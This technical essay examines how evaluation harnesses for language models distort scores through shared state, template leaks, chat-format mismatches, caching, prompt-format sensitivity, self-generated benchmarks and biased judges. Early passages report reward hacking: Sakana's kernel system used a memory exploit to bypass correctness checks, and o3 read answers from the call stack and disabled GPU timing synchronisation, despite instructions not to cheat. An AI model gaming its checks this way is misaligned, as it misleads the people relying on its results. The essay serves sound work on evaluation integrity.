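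The best-known memory fault in such an evaluation involved Sakana AI, a Japanese company. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models propose kernels, an evaluation program tests and times them, and the fast ones that pass serve as examples for the next round. Outsiders failed to reproduce the claimed speedups, and the company then admitted the problem, according to the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Lange and colleagues write that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases. They credit a Twitter user who tested the kernels, and they have since tightened the evaluation code. Their description fits the reused-memory pattern, but the fault may have been a different one.

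A small percentage matters more here than in an ordinary benchmark because the system searches for speed. A kernel that passes the correctness check without doing any work looks like the best one so far, and the system would build on it in the next round. Speed scores also have no upper limit. If 2% of the items on an accuracy test leak, the score rises by at most two percentage points. If four kernels out of 200 get a false 100x speedup, they raise an average speedup of 1.5x to almost 3.5x.

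Sakana AI's later work suggests that distortions of this size do occur. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49 times. Those tasks had various faults, some of which let a kernel skip redundant work or fit one particular input, so the difference can't be attributed to memory reuse alone. Some of the false speedups were 50 to 120 times.

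This can happen without the model intending it. An empty kernel could be a deliberate trick or a failed attempt that happened to pass. NIST argues that the evaluator's intent is what matters for the validity of a measurement, and a kernel that does nothing violates that intent in both cases.

KernelBench also had a milder form of the problem. Some of its tasks used recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step of a sequence to the next. These networks stored the state inside the model object, where it could affect the next call. In the new version, the caller passes the state in and receives it back, so two calls with the same inputs should give the same output.

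### Answers on the call stack

While a Python function runs, the functions that called it wait for it to return, and their variables stay in memory. This chain of waiting functions is the call stack. Python lets a running function inspect it, which debuggers and error reports need. So if a scorer stores the correct answer in a variable and then calls the model's code, that code can read the answer.

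METR found such a leak in a task that asked o3 to write a fast GPU program. The scorer calculated the correct result and then called o3's program in the same process. The program retrieved that result through the call stack and returned it. When it was imported, the program had also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish, so the solution appeared correct and almost instantaneous. METR asked o3 ten times whether such a plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

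Asking models not to do this has had little effect so far. On a different task, METR added instructions to solve the problem as intended, not to cheat, or not to exploit the scoring. With each instruction, o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most of its 20 attempts. Across HCAST, METR's broad collection of software tasks, o3 exploited the scoring or setup in 0.7% of runs, and on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so more than 43 times as often. METR suggests the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, but notes that those tasks were also harder and that the surrounding software differed.

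The narrow fix is to have the scorer calculate the correct result only after the model's code has returned. This also removes the leftover result in GPU memory, provided each trial uses new inputs. But the model's code can still replace functions that the scorer will call later. A separate grading environment solves both problems because it keeps the scorer's variables and functions in a process that the model's code can't reach.

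### How often shared state changes a result

Nobody seems to have counted these faults in evaluation harnesses, but software engineers have counted similar ones in the tests that developers write for their own programs. Such tests often run one after another in the same process. A test is order-dependent if it passes in one order and fails in another, usually because an earlier test left some state behind.

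Gruber and colleagues ran the tests of 22,352 Python projects 200 times in a fixed order and 200 times in random orders. Of 876,186 tests, 7,571 gave inconsistent results, and 4,461 of those (59%) were order-dependent, or about one in 200 of all tests. When the researchers ran the order-dependent tests alone, most of them (3,168) passed. These tests failed only after another test had changed some shared state. Another 738 failed alone because they needed an earlier test to set something up. The researchers couldn't classify the remaining 555. Of the projects labelled as artificial intelligence, 6.6% had at least one inconsistent test, against 4.5% of projects overall, but this difference rests on 17 projects and could be chance.

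JavaScript projects show the same problem with a different main cause. In *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025), Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues reordered the tests of 81 projects that use the Jest testing framework and found 55 order-dependent tests in 10 of them. Shared files caused 13. The other 42 came from mocks, which are functions that a test substitutes for real ones. *JS-TOD* (2025), which describes the tool used in the study, gives an example. One test calls a mock logging function and checks that it received one call, and another checks that it has received none. The second test passes if it runs before the first and fails if it runs after, because the mock's counter keeps its value.

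All 55 JavaScript faults were between tests in the same file. Hashemi and colleagues also tried ten different orders of the files and found no faults between files. Jest gives each test file its own copies of the imported modules, so a replaced function in one file can't affect another. The result is roughly what would be expected if that isolation works, but it doesn't prove that it does, since ten orders could easily miss a rare fault.

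These figures show how readily ordinary code leaves state behind, but they can't be converted into a rate of wrong benchmark scores. A disturbance in a developer's test shows up as a failure because the correct outcome is known, whereas a benchmark score has no known correct value, so a disturbed score of 71% looks as plausible as an undisturbed 73%. Always running tests in the same order only hides the problem, since adding or removing a test can break the others, as Gruber and colleagues warn. Adding a benchmark to a suite could likewise change the scores on the benchmarks that run after it.

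### What separate processes cost

Running payload code, model and scorer in separate processes would close many of these channels at once, but it can slow the run and make debugging harder. Starting a process and importing a large model library typically takes several seconds. At five seconds an item, doing this for each of 1,000 items would add 83 minutes. In a single process, a developer can follow a question from the dataset into the model and back with one debugger, and an error message lists every function involved. With two processes, the debugger stops at the boundary, and a mistake in the first may only appear as a puzzling failure in the second.

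The added time is a strong objection to starting a new process for every item, but it matters little if the harness starts only one per run. Building all the payloads in advance takes one extra process, which starts quickly if it doesn't import a model library. A separate process per item is mostly worthwhile when the items run model-written code, and those items are often slow anyway. Lange and colleagues, for instance, put the time to compile a single GPU kernel at a minute or more, so another five seconds adds little.

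Harnesses can also isolate groups of tests without repeating slow setup. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that runs the common setup once, saves the resulting environment and gives each group a fresh copy. The setup step receives no test inputs, so the copies can't carry information from one group to the next.

The debugging objection is harder to dismiss, but it leaves out the time spent looking for faults caused by shared state. Gruber and colleagues found most order-dependent tests within 50 reruns, but new ones kept appearing until about 150. The JavaScript study took about 121 hours of computer time for 81 projects. A reasonable compromise is to let developers run everything in one process while they write code, and to use separate processes for any published score. If the two modes produce different payload files, the developer has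 found a hidden dependence. A task that fails only in a separate process probably relied on something the model library had set up, like the 738 Python tests that failed when run alone.

Separate processes provide this isolation only if they start without the parent's state. On Linux, Python's multiprocessing module before version 3.14 created a new process by default by copying the existing one, including its imported modules, replaced functions and the current state of its random-number generators. A payload process created this way after the model has loaded starts with everything it was supposed to be isolated from. Even a fresh process normally inherits its parent's environment variables, so the harness has to set those explicitly.

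## How templates and examples leak information

Separate processes can't protect a test if the payload already contains the answer. The code that builds the payload can leak the answer by filling a template from the wrong field or by including the test question among the worked examples. Templates also let the model under test influence its own inputs, because chat models need a prompt format that comes with the model.

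### Answer fields in prompt templates

A template for the photosynthesis question needs only the question and the options, but the harness usually gives it the whole row. In the source code of lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Class*, the function that builds a prompt gets the test item's question, options and correct answer in one statement, then writes the final turn from only the question and options. It uses the same helper function to write worked examples with their answers included, so one wrong argument in the call for the test item would leak its answer. The harness also uses the test item's row to fill in the task's description and the words that open each worked answer, so a wrong field name in either could print the answer too.

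Wrong field names are easy to miss because datasets use the same name for different things. A developer might write this template for a reading test, where the `context` field holds a passage:

```
Background: {{ context }}
Question: {{ question }}
Options: {{ options }}
Answer:
```

Task files in lm-evaluation-harness can inherit from other task files, so a second developer can include this one and change only the dataset. If the new dataset uses `context` for an explanation of the correct answer, the template prints the explanation above the question. The harness reports no error because the field exists and contains text.

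If every row has an explanation, the score jumps towards 100% and someone will probably investigate. If only one row in 20 has one, the score rises by a few points at most, which looks normal.

The repair is to list the fields that the template may use and pass only those. In Jinja, the template language that the harness uses, it takes a few lines:

```python
from jinja2 import Environment, StrictUndefined

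env = Environment(undefined=StrictUndefined)
template = env.from_string(template_text)

allowed = ("question", "options")
visible = {name: row[name] for name in allowed}
payload = template.render(visible)
```

By default, Jinja prints nothing for a missing field, so the faulty template would produce an empty "Background:" line and the run would continue. The strict setting stops the run instead, and the developer can then delete that line from the template. The list of allowed fields has to belong to the dataset, because if it belonged to the template, the second task would inherit it along with the fault.

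Developers can also have lm-evaluation-harness generate templates from a short mapping that names the question, answer and option fields. Its documentation describes this as less error-prone than writing them by hand. Neither method helps if an allowed field gives the answer away, for example because the dataset always lists the correct option first. Shuffling the options with a fixed seed prevents this.

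### Worked examples that include the test item

Few-shot examples include their answers, so the harness must exclude the current question from them. If it draws k examples at random from all N test items, the current item appears among its own examples with probability k/N. With five examples, that probability is 0.5% in a test of 1,000 items and 10% in a test of 50. By the earlier formula, a model with a true score of 60% would get 64% on the smaller test.

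Using other test items as examples does less harm, because the model retains nothing between requests. These examples can still leak answers when they share a passage with the item being tested or nearly duplicate it.

A task in lm-evaluation-harness can specify which dataset split supplies the examples. If it doesn't, the harness tries the training split, then the validation split, and finally the test split, with a warning that using the test split is not recommended. When the configuration gives the same name for the example split and the test split, the harness passes the current item to the code that picks examples, so that the code can exclude it. But a task that falls back on the test split has no example split in its configuration, so unless another part of the harness fills in the name, the names don't match and the harness doesn't pass the item. Comparing the items themselves would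 work in both cases.

An agent's scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic around its model, may include demonstrations that its developers wrote or collected, and these can contain test items. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from TAU-bench Airline, a set of 50 customer-service tasks such as changing a flight. The benchmark's official code includes a few-shot agent that loads its demonstrations from a file, and that file contained items from the test set. The team discovered this after spending about $1,000 on runs with the agent, when they searched the logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find specified behaviour in transcripts.

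Kapoor and colleagues discarded every result from that agent and did not estimate how much the leak had raised its scores. They kept the results of a general-purpose agent, whose scores on the same 50 tasks ranged from 10% to 56% across 14 models. The two agents have different prompts and tools, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the leak's effect.

The platform separates the benchmark, which supplies the tasks and the scoring, from the agent, which is a function that takes tasks and returns answers. The test items leaked anyway because they were already in the agent's files when the run began. Automated log analysis found the fault, and Kapoor and colleagues conclude that such analysis is essential. A simpler check, which needs no model, would have been to compare the example file with the test set before the first run. Log analysis would still be useful for finding reworded test items,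 which a text comparison misses.

### Why chat templates need the model

A model's chat template defines the special markers for each speaker's turn, and developers usually distribute it with the tokenizer. The harness therefore has to look up the format in the model's own files to present a question as a user's message.

lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates* describes what changes when an evaluator turns chat formatting on. Its example is the question "What color is the sky?" with the answer "blue".

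| | Plain text | Chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Around the question | Nothing | Markers for the user's turn |
| Between "Answer:" and the answer | A space | A marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| Separator added before the answer | A space | An empty string |
| Worked examples | One continuous text | Alternating user and assistant turns |

The missing space matters because many tokenizers have one token for a word with a space before it and another for the same word without one. In a multiple-choice test scored by log P(c | x), chat formatting adds markers to the payload x and can also change the tokens of the option c. Separate turns also make the worked answers look like the model's own earlier replies, whereas in plain text they are part of the prompt. An evaluator can turn off the separate turns and keep the rest of the chat format.

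In EleutherAI's harness, a tokenizer may have several named templates, and the evaluator can pick one. If the tokenizer has only one template and the evaluator requests another by name, the harness logs a warning and uses the one available. For older tokenizers with no template, the harness uses a general default and warns that this is "very error-prone", because developers often train models with a different format. If the model class has no tokenizer, the company that runs the model does the formatting, and the harness has no access to the final text.

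According to NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type*, some tasks need a tokenizer from Hugging Face, where names are often capitalized differently from NVIDIA's lower-case internal names, and a mismatch can make the run fail. Running with the wrong tokenizer is worse than a failed run because it may produce a believable score.

### Saved requests with the wrong label

When lm-evaluation-harness saves requests, it labels them with the task's name, the number of worked examples, the system instruction, the chat settings, the tokenizer's name and some details about parallel processes. A later run with the same label loads the saved requests instead of rebuilding them.

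Suppose model B is a retrained version of model A with a new chat format but the old tokenizer name. If the evaluator tests A first, the harness sends B the requests it built for A. B's tokenizer doesn't recognise A's turn markers and splits them into ordinary characters, so B receives text with no clear turns. B's score probably falls, but the log shows a normal run. Adding a fingerprint of the chat template's text to the label would prevent this.

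The label also leaves out the text of the prompt template and the seed for choosing examples. An evaluator who deletes the faulty "Background:" line and reruns the task with saving turned on would get the old payloads, including the leaked answers. Someone who changed the seed to measure how much the choice of examples matters would send the same examples again, and might conclude that the choice doesn't matter. The harness has an option to rebuild the saved requests, but the evaluator has to know to use it.

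Saved replies can fail in a similar way. *Response Cache*, part of the documentation for lmms-eval, a harness for models that handle images and other media, describes how the harness looks up saved replies by task name and item number. Each model gets its own file of replies, based on a "best-effort" identity such as its version name. The lookup doesn't include the prompt, so after a change to the template the harness can return replies to the old prompt. If the items are renumbered, it can return the reply to a different question. A safe lookup needs both the prompt and the model. The reply cache in lm-evaluation-harness has the opposite gap because it leaves out the model's name.

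### Dates, default instructions and length limits

Some chat templates add text that appears in neither the dataset nor the task file, often today's date. Two models tested a week apart then get different payloads, and a question about how long ago something happened may have a different correct answer. The effect on most questions is probably tiny, but an evaluator who compares the payload files has to sort these harmless differences from real faults. Passing a fixed date to the template solves this if the template accepts one.

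Some templates insert a default system message, such as an instruction to be a helpful assistant, when the harness supplies none. lm-evaluation-harness creates a system message only if the evaluator gives an instruction or the task has a description. The same model can therefore receive the default message on tasks without a description but not on tasks with one. Setting the same system message for every task and model removes this difference, but some models' formats have no place for a system message, so the harness has to put it in the user's turn.

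Instructions from different sources can also contradict each other. Kapoor and colleagues found this with AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks. The benchmark told agents to return a blank answer if they couldn't find the information, but the scaffold told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, and the scorer counted it as an attempt, which lowered their accuracy even though nothing had leaked.

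Length limits can change how many worked examples a model receives. For example, a question of 500 tokens and five examples of 900 tokens each total 5,000 tokens. A model with a limit of 32,000 tokens gets all five examples. For a model with a limit of 4,096, the question and four examples come to 4,100 tokens, so the harness sends only three examples. A second model with the same official limit might have a tokenizer that needs 5% fewer tokens for the same text. The question and four examples then take 3,895 tokens, so this model gets four examples, provided the reply is short. The evaluator can avoid this difference by using the same number of examples for every model, chosen so that they all have room for the reply.

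### How much formatting changes scores

Small changes in prompt format can have large effects on a model's accuracy. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported differences of up to 76 percentage points on tasks from the Super-NaturalInstructions collection.

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples, trying 30 options that included commas, hash signs and line breaks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The researchers could put any of these models first by choosing the character. Larger models weren't much less sensitive. On CommonsenseQA, another test, the gap was 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 29.1 for the 8-billion one.

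The gap between the best and worst of 30 separator characters overstates the variation an evaluator would usually see. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6% on MMLU with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?", a gap of 45.6 points. Its average over all the characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark accounts for more than half of that variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be just under 6 points, still more than enough to reorder models that score within a few points of each other.

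Su and colleagues put all the worked examples into one user message. Their result may not carry over to a format with separate turns, because there the chat template's markers divide the examples. They also found a simple remedy. Telling the model which character separates the examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by 14.2 points.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) instead varied the instructions about how to answer. The question and options stayed the same, but the prompt asked for a plain answer, a JSON object, labelled lines, labelled lines between delimiters, or some reasoning followed by an answer. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, five times in each format, giving 140,000 replies. For each benchmark, Mehta subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest, and did the same for the share of replies from which the scorer could extract an answer.

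| Model | Average range in accuracy | Average range in readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 points | 96.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 points | 74.3 points |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 points | 28.4 points |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |

Most of the variation seems to come from replies that the scorer couldn't read. When the prompt asked for JSON, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with the marks that set off a block of code. The scorer could read only 2.8% of its JSON replies and marked 0.7% as correct. A scorer that removed those marks first would presumably have marked many more as correct. Mehta also limited replies to 24 tokens, which leaves almost no room for the format that asks for reasoning. The ranges therefore reflect the scorer and the settings as much as the models. They show how far a harness can understate what a model knows, but they don't mean that Phi-4 knows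 less when asked for JSON.

Qwen-2.5-72B was the largest model and the least sensitive, but Mehta cautions that four models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences. The Llama results also suggest that size alone doesn't eliminate the sensitivity. All the models in both studies date from 2024, so newer ones may be less sensitive.

### Identical text or each model's own format

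Evaluators disagree about whether to give every model exactly the same text or the format it learned in training. Identical text rules out the prompts as a cause of differences in scores.

But using identical text can still favour one model over another, as Su and colleagues showed with a shared separator. Plain text also lacks the marker after which a chat model learned to answer, so the model may do worse than it would in a real product. The evaluator would then be measuring how well it handles unfamiliar input as well as what it knows.

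Using the model's own format avoids that problem, but the developer controls that format. A default system message with an instruction to think carefully would count as part of the model, and a competing model without one would look weaker.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) bases a similar choice on what the evaluator wants to claim. It covers the tools, memory and control logic around agents rather than chat templates, but the same reasoning applies. To claim that one system beats another under shared conditions, an evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one setup or a fixed set of setups chosen in advance. To make a claim about the best a system can do, the evaluator should use the strongest credible setup for it. If each system uses its own setup, the evaluator should report that the comparison is between whole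 systems.

This advice is sensible, but OpenAI has an interest in how evaluators test its models. It asks them to include runs with Codex, its own coding tool, and suggests Codex as a possible shared setup for comparing coding agents. Because OpenAI built Codex, it may suit OpenAI's models best.

The earlier suggestion of a neutral list of messages, with each model's format added at the last moment, is a compromise between the two. The payload for item i and model m is then

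payloadᵢ,ₘ = wₘ(f(D, T, s, i))

where f, the function from the earlier design rule, produces the messages and wₘ is a wrapper that adds model m's markers. The harness logs the messages and the wrapped text.

This deals with most of the faults above. The wrapper receives only messages, so it can't print an answer field. If the harness saves the messages before wrapping them, a wrong tokenizer name can't give one model another model's format. Dates and default system messages can still get in, but they show up in the log as differences between the messages and the wrapped text. The number of worked examples is part of T, so the wrapper can't change it.

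lm-evaluation-harness is already close to this design. Its prompt function builds a list of messages and applies the chat template only at the end. But it does both in one function and saves the requests afterwards, with the template already applied. Saving the messages one step earlier would provide most of the benefit.

The compromise works less well for multiple-choice tests that use log-probabilities. The space before each option depends on the format, so the wrapper has to adjust the options as well as the payload. The compromise is also incomplete when another company runs the model and adds the markers on its own servers, because the evaluator can log only the messages. A base model has no chat format, so a comparison with a chat model still depends on how the evaluator turns the messages into plain text.

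It also doesn't make the shared content neutral, since the separators, labels and instructions in the messages may suit one model better. Mehta recommends testing several formats and reporting the range of scores along with the share of readable replies. Testing five formats costs five times as much as testing one. For the cost of one format, each item can instead be assigned one of the five at random, with the same assignment for every model. The average score then depends less on any single format. With 1,000 items, however, each format gets only about 200. A 60% score on 200 items has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this method would reveal a gap of 20 points between formats but not one of three.

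## When a model helps to write its own test

The earlier design rule keeps the model under test out of the payload code, but not out of the dataset. If that model helped to make the dataset, payload code that follows the rule exactly can still build a test that suits the model unusually well or badly. This happens more often now that evaluators use language models to produce new tests quickly and cheaply.

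A model can affect its own test in four ways, even without training-data contamination. It can write the questions, and it can supply the reference answers. Evaluators can keep or drop items according to which ones it fails. The harness can also choose each new input based on the model's earlier replies. A closely related model, such as another version from the same developer, can have a similar but usually weaker effect.

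### Writing the questions and the answer key

Self-bias is the extra advantage that a model gets on a benchmark it generated. To measure it, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, first divided the model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test, because tests differ in difficulty. They then compared this ratio on the model's own test with the ratio on a human-written one:

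self-bias = (own accuracy ÷ reference average) on the generated test − (own accuracy ÷ reference average) on the human test

Suppose the reference models average 60% on both tests, and the model scores 66% on its own test and 60% on the human-written test. Its self-bias is 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10, or six percentage points in this example.

Seven models generated tests of mathematics and language understanding. The researchers also let each model control only one part of a test at a time, to separate the causes. Where they needed new wording or labels, they used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human annotators.

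| What the model supplied | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Everything | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The separate effects add up to more than the total, so they must overlap, but the answer key clearly matters most. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and the scorer marks the mistake as correct.

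Suppose model A writes the answer key for 100 questions and gets 12 wrong, which is about the average error rate that o3-mini found in the generated tests. If A gives the same answers when tested, it scores 100. Model B answers 90 of the questions correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to A's. About 79 of its correct answers match the key. The other 11 or so are marked wrong because the key is wrong, so B scores about 79 even though it answers more questions correctly than A.

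These measurements have weaknesses. Some models had trained on the human-written benchmarks, which raised their scores there and made their self-bias look smaller. And o3-mini comes from the same company as two of the seven generators, so it may share some of their errors. Evaluators can still remove the largest source of self-bias by getting the answer key from people or from a program that calculates the answers, even if a model writes the questions.

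### Shared style

Translation tests don't need an answer key, so the effect of the questions is easier to isolate. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write 200 passages for each language pair, then had each model translate all the passages. Either an independent scoring program or the model that wrote the passages graded the translations. The researchers compared each model's average rank, from first to third, on its own test with its average rank on the other two models' tests.

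The table shows the advantage, measured in ranking places, for translation into English from four languages in which the models are less proficient, including Bemba and Aymara.

| Model | Wrote the passages | Wrote the passages and graded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

When the models did both jobs, each one ranked itself first.

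Part of the advantage came from the choice of passages. Models that had to write a translation along with each passage produced passages they could translate better. Style also contributed. In languages it writes poorly, a model falls back on a few patterns of its own, which it translates better than its competitors do. Of Gemini's passages, 22.3% were highly repetitive, compared with none of Claude's. Xu and colleagues then compared the 50 least varied passages from each model with the 50 most varied. On the most varied passages, the advantage fell from 0.24 to 0.17 places for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude.

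When the passages were in English, self-bias was at most 0.15 places and was often negative. For open-ended questions in English and Korean, bias was near zero for Gemini and Claude. GPT-4.1's advantage was about 0.2 places in both languages, nearly the same as in Bemba, although the researchers report near-zero bias for these questions.

### Later studies find smaller effects

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six to eight models write 16,669 questions on computer science, mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and had 10 to 12 models answer them. They describe the advantage models have on questions from their own family as "typically modest". On the English computer science questions, which had the most families, six of the eight families did better on their own questions, by at most 2.6 percentage points. Qwen did 3.1 points worse and Claude 9.1 points worse.

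As Zheng and colleagues warn, a family that writes harder questions will appear biased against itself. Qwen and Claude did write the two hardest sets. Across all the answering models, accuracy was 84.6% on Qwen's questions and averaged about 88.8% on the other sets, a drop of 4.2 points. Qwen's own drop was only 3.1 points, so relative to the other models it did about a point better on its own questions. For Claude, difficulty accounts for only about 3 of the 9.1 points. These corrections are rough because the difficulty figures leave out answers that a judge graded. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, corrects more carefully by subtracting each model's average and each question's average before comparing scores on own-family and other conversations.

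Better answer keys may explain part of the difference from the 2025 results. Zheng and colleagues removed questions that a separate judge flagged as ambiguous or wrongly answered. Two people then checked a sample of 146 questions, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in 5 (3.4%). By comparison, about 12% of the labels in the *Silencer* tests were wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

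Two other studies found no clear advantage for the generator. In *UniCode* (2025), a programming benchmark, six models' scores on problems written by o4-mini had a correlation of 0.984 with their scores on problems written by DeepSeek-R1. But the models differed so much in ability that the correlation could stay that high even if one of them gained several points on its own problems. In *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models handle conflicting social roles, GPT-4.1 had no advantage on its own scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest both on those and on scenarios written by another model.

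DeepSeek models wrote and checked the problems in *AutoCodeBench* (2025). *AutoCodeBench* describes the probable bias towards DeepSeek as minimal. It adds that such bias is becoming harder to measure because developers increasingly train models on the outputs of other model families.

### Judges that prefer their own students

Training on another model's outputs can also affect grading. If a model learns from GPT-4o's answers and GPT-4o then judges its replies, GPT-4o may prefer features that came from its own writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem and measured it with three judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. Each judge answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. All three judges then compared the students' replies in pairs.

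Let w be the win rate that a judge gives its own student, and v the win rate that the other judge gives the same student. The preference leakage score is the average, over both judges in a pair, of

(w − m) ÷ m, where m = (w + v) ÷ 2

For example, a score of 23.6% would arise if each judge gave its own student about 62% of the wins and the other judge gave that student about 38%.

| Relation between the judge and the source of the training answers | Leakage score |
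|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These scores are for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, leakage was close to zero even though each judge graded its own student, so the problem isn't universal. The score measures only how far two judges disagree, not which of them is closer to human opinion.

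Shared style explains some of the preference. When another model rewrote the GPT-4o and Gemini students' replies to remove their style, the score in that experiment fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the format instead lowered it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, neither change reduced the score by more than about a quarter. The judges could barely recognise their own students' replies, so the preference doesn't seem to depend on recognising them. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

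AI judges don't always prefer AI text. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave human essays an average of 66.2 and AI essays 66.4, while AI markers gave the AI essays lower scores. But the study compared AI writing with human writing, not writing from models related to one judge with writing from models related to another.

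Li and colleagues found that telling a GPT-4 judge to avoid the bias didn't reduce it. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly preferred a related model than wrongly preferred its opponent. The difference was 17.8 points without a correction, 18.3 with the instruction, and 7.3 with an adjustment estimated on separate examples. Evaluators can also choose unrelated judges. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small models trained on larger models' answers, used judges from three companies and excluded the families of both teacher and student. The judges graded against the source article, because grading against the teacher's answer would reward imitation.

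### Keeping the questions that a model fails

Evaluators often make a benchmark harder by dropping the questions that a strong model can answer. This puts that model at a disadvantage even if every question is fair. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 questions, with this overlap:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 45 | 15 |
| A wrong | 15 | 25 |

If the evaluator keeps only the 40 questions that A failed, A scores 0 and B scores 15 out of 40, or 37.5%. Filtering by B's failures would reverse the result. The two models score the same on the full set, so the difference comes entirely from the filter.

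Retesting A only partly fixes this. Suppose A always solves 50 of the 100 questions, never solves 30, and solves the other 20 half the time. The 40 it failed include 10 of those 20, so on a second attempt it solves about 5 of the 40 (12.5%), still far below B. A's first result was partly bad luck, but the filter also selected the 30 questions that A can't solve.

*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) audited a benchmark that compares an agent's results with and without a supplied "skill". In cases selected because the skill seemed to hurt, success rates were 56.2 points lower with it. In separate trials of the same cases, they were only 9.9 points lower, so the selection had exaggerated the loss. Selecting for success biases results upwards instead. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that choosing the best of several tuned setups and reporting its score on the same data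 consistently overstated performance.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested filtering with 18 language models on four datasets. The filter removed questions that simple classifiers could answer from a model's internal representation of the text. Models usually fell several places in the ranking when the filter used their own base model, and none rose. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. Human annotators had disagreed more about the remaining questions, so some may have been ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

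The problem also occurs when people write the questions. For two rounds of another dataset, ANLI, people wrote questions to fool the model RoBERTa-Large. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on them, while most other models scored at about chance. These models are old and small, but a newer model would also score lower on questions selected because it got them wrong.

A filter based on one model can also fail to make the test hard for other models. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes legal multiple-choice questions whose options gave clues to the answer. The filter removed items until Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% with the questions hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items with the questions hidden.

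Evaluators can avoid much of this by selecting items for quality instead of difficulty. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026), for example, independent judges rated how well each item measured the intended trait, not how a model would answer it. If selection has to use model replies, evaluators can choose items using half of the replies and calculate scores from the other half. *Forty Questions* (2026) used this method to find questions that reveal which model is answering. Ten selected questions identified the model 81.1% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. Only four of the first ten questions selected were the same in both halves, so the selection depends a good deal on chance.

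### Inputs that depend on earlier replies

Some evaluations must use the model's replies to choose the next input. In adaptive testing, the harness gives harder questions after correct answers and easier ones after mistakes. In the simplest statistical model of such a test, a question that the test-taker answers correctly with probability p provides information p(1 − p) about ability. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so one question of well-matched difficulty provides about as much information as 25 very easy ones.

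Automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for inputs that make a model behave badly, depends even more on the model's replies. If a model gives dangerous advice only after an unusual series of requests, a fixed list of questions will probably miss it. A program that follows up on partial successes has a better chance. Barring the program from using the replies would make the test cleaner but much less useful for finding weaknesses.

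The evaluator can limit the test's dependence on the model under test to the text of that model's replies. This requires a generator from a different model family, running in its own process, that receives only the text of each reply and returns only the text of the next message. Replies can still influence the generator, for example by including instructions, so the harness should mark them as data and log every exchange.

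If the generator finds 40 failures in 1,000 attempts, the model doesn't necessarily fail 4% of the time in ordinary use. The 40 inputs also aren't a fair test of other models, because the generator found them by searching for this model's failures.

To compare models, the evaluator can save the inputs as a fixed dataset and give them to every model in new runs, including the one the generator originally tested. The payloads then follow the design rule again. Conversations are harder to reuse because they contain the first model's replies. Replaying a full conversation makes another model continue from replies it didn't write, while sending only the user's messages may result in follow-up questions that don't fit the new model's replies.

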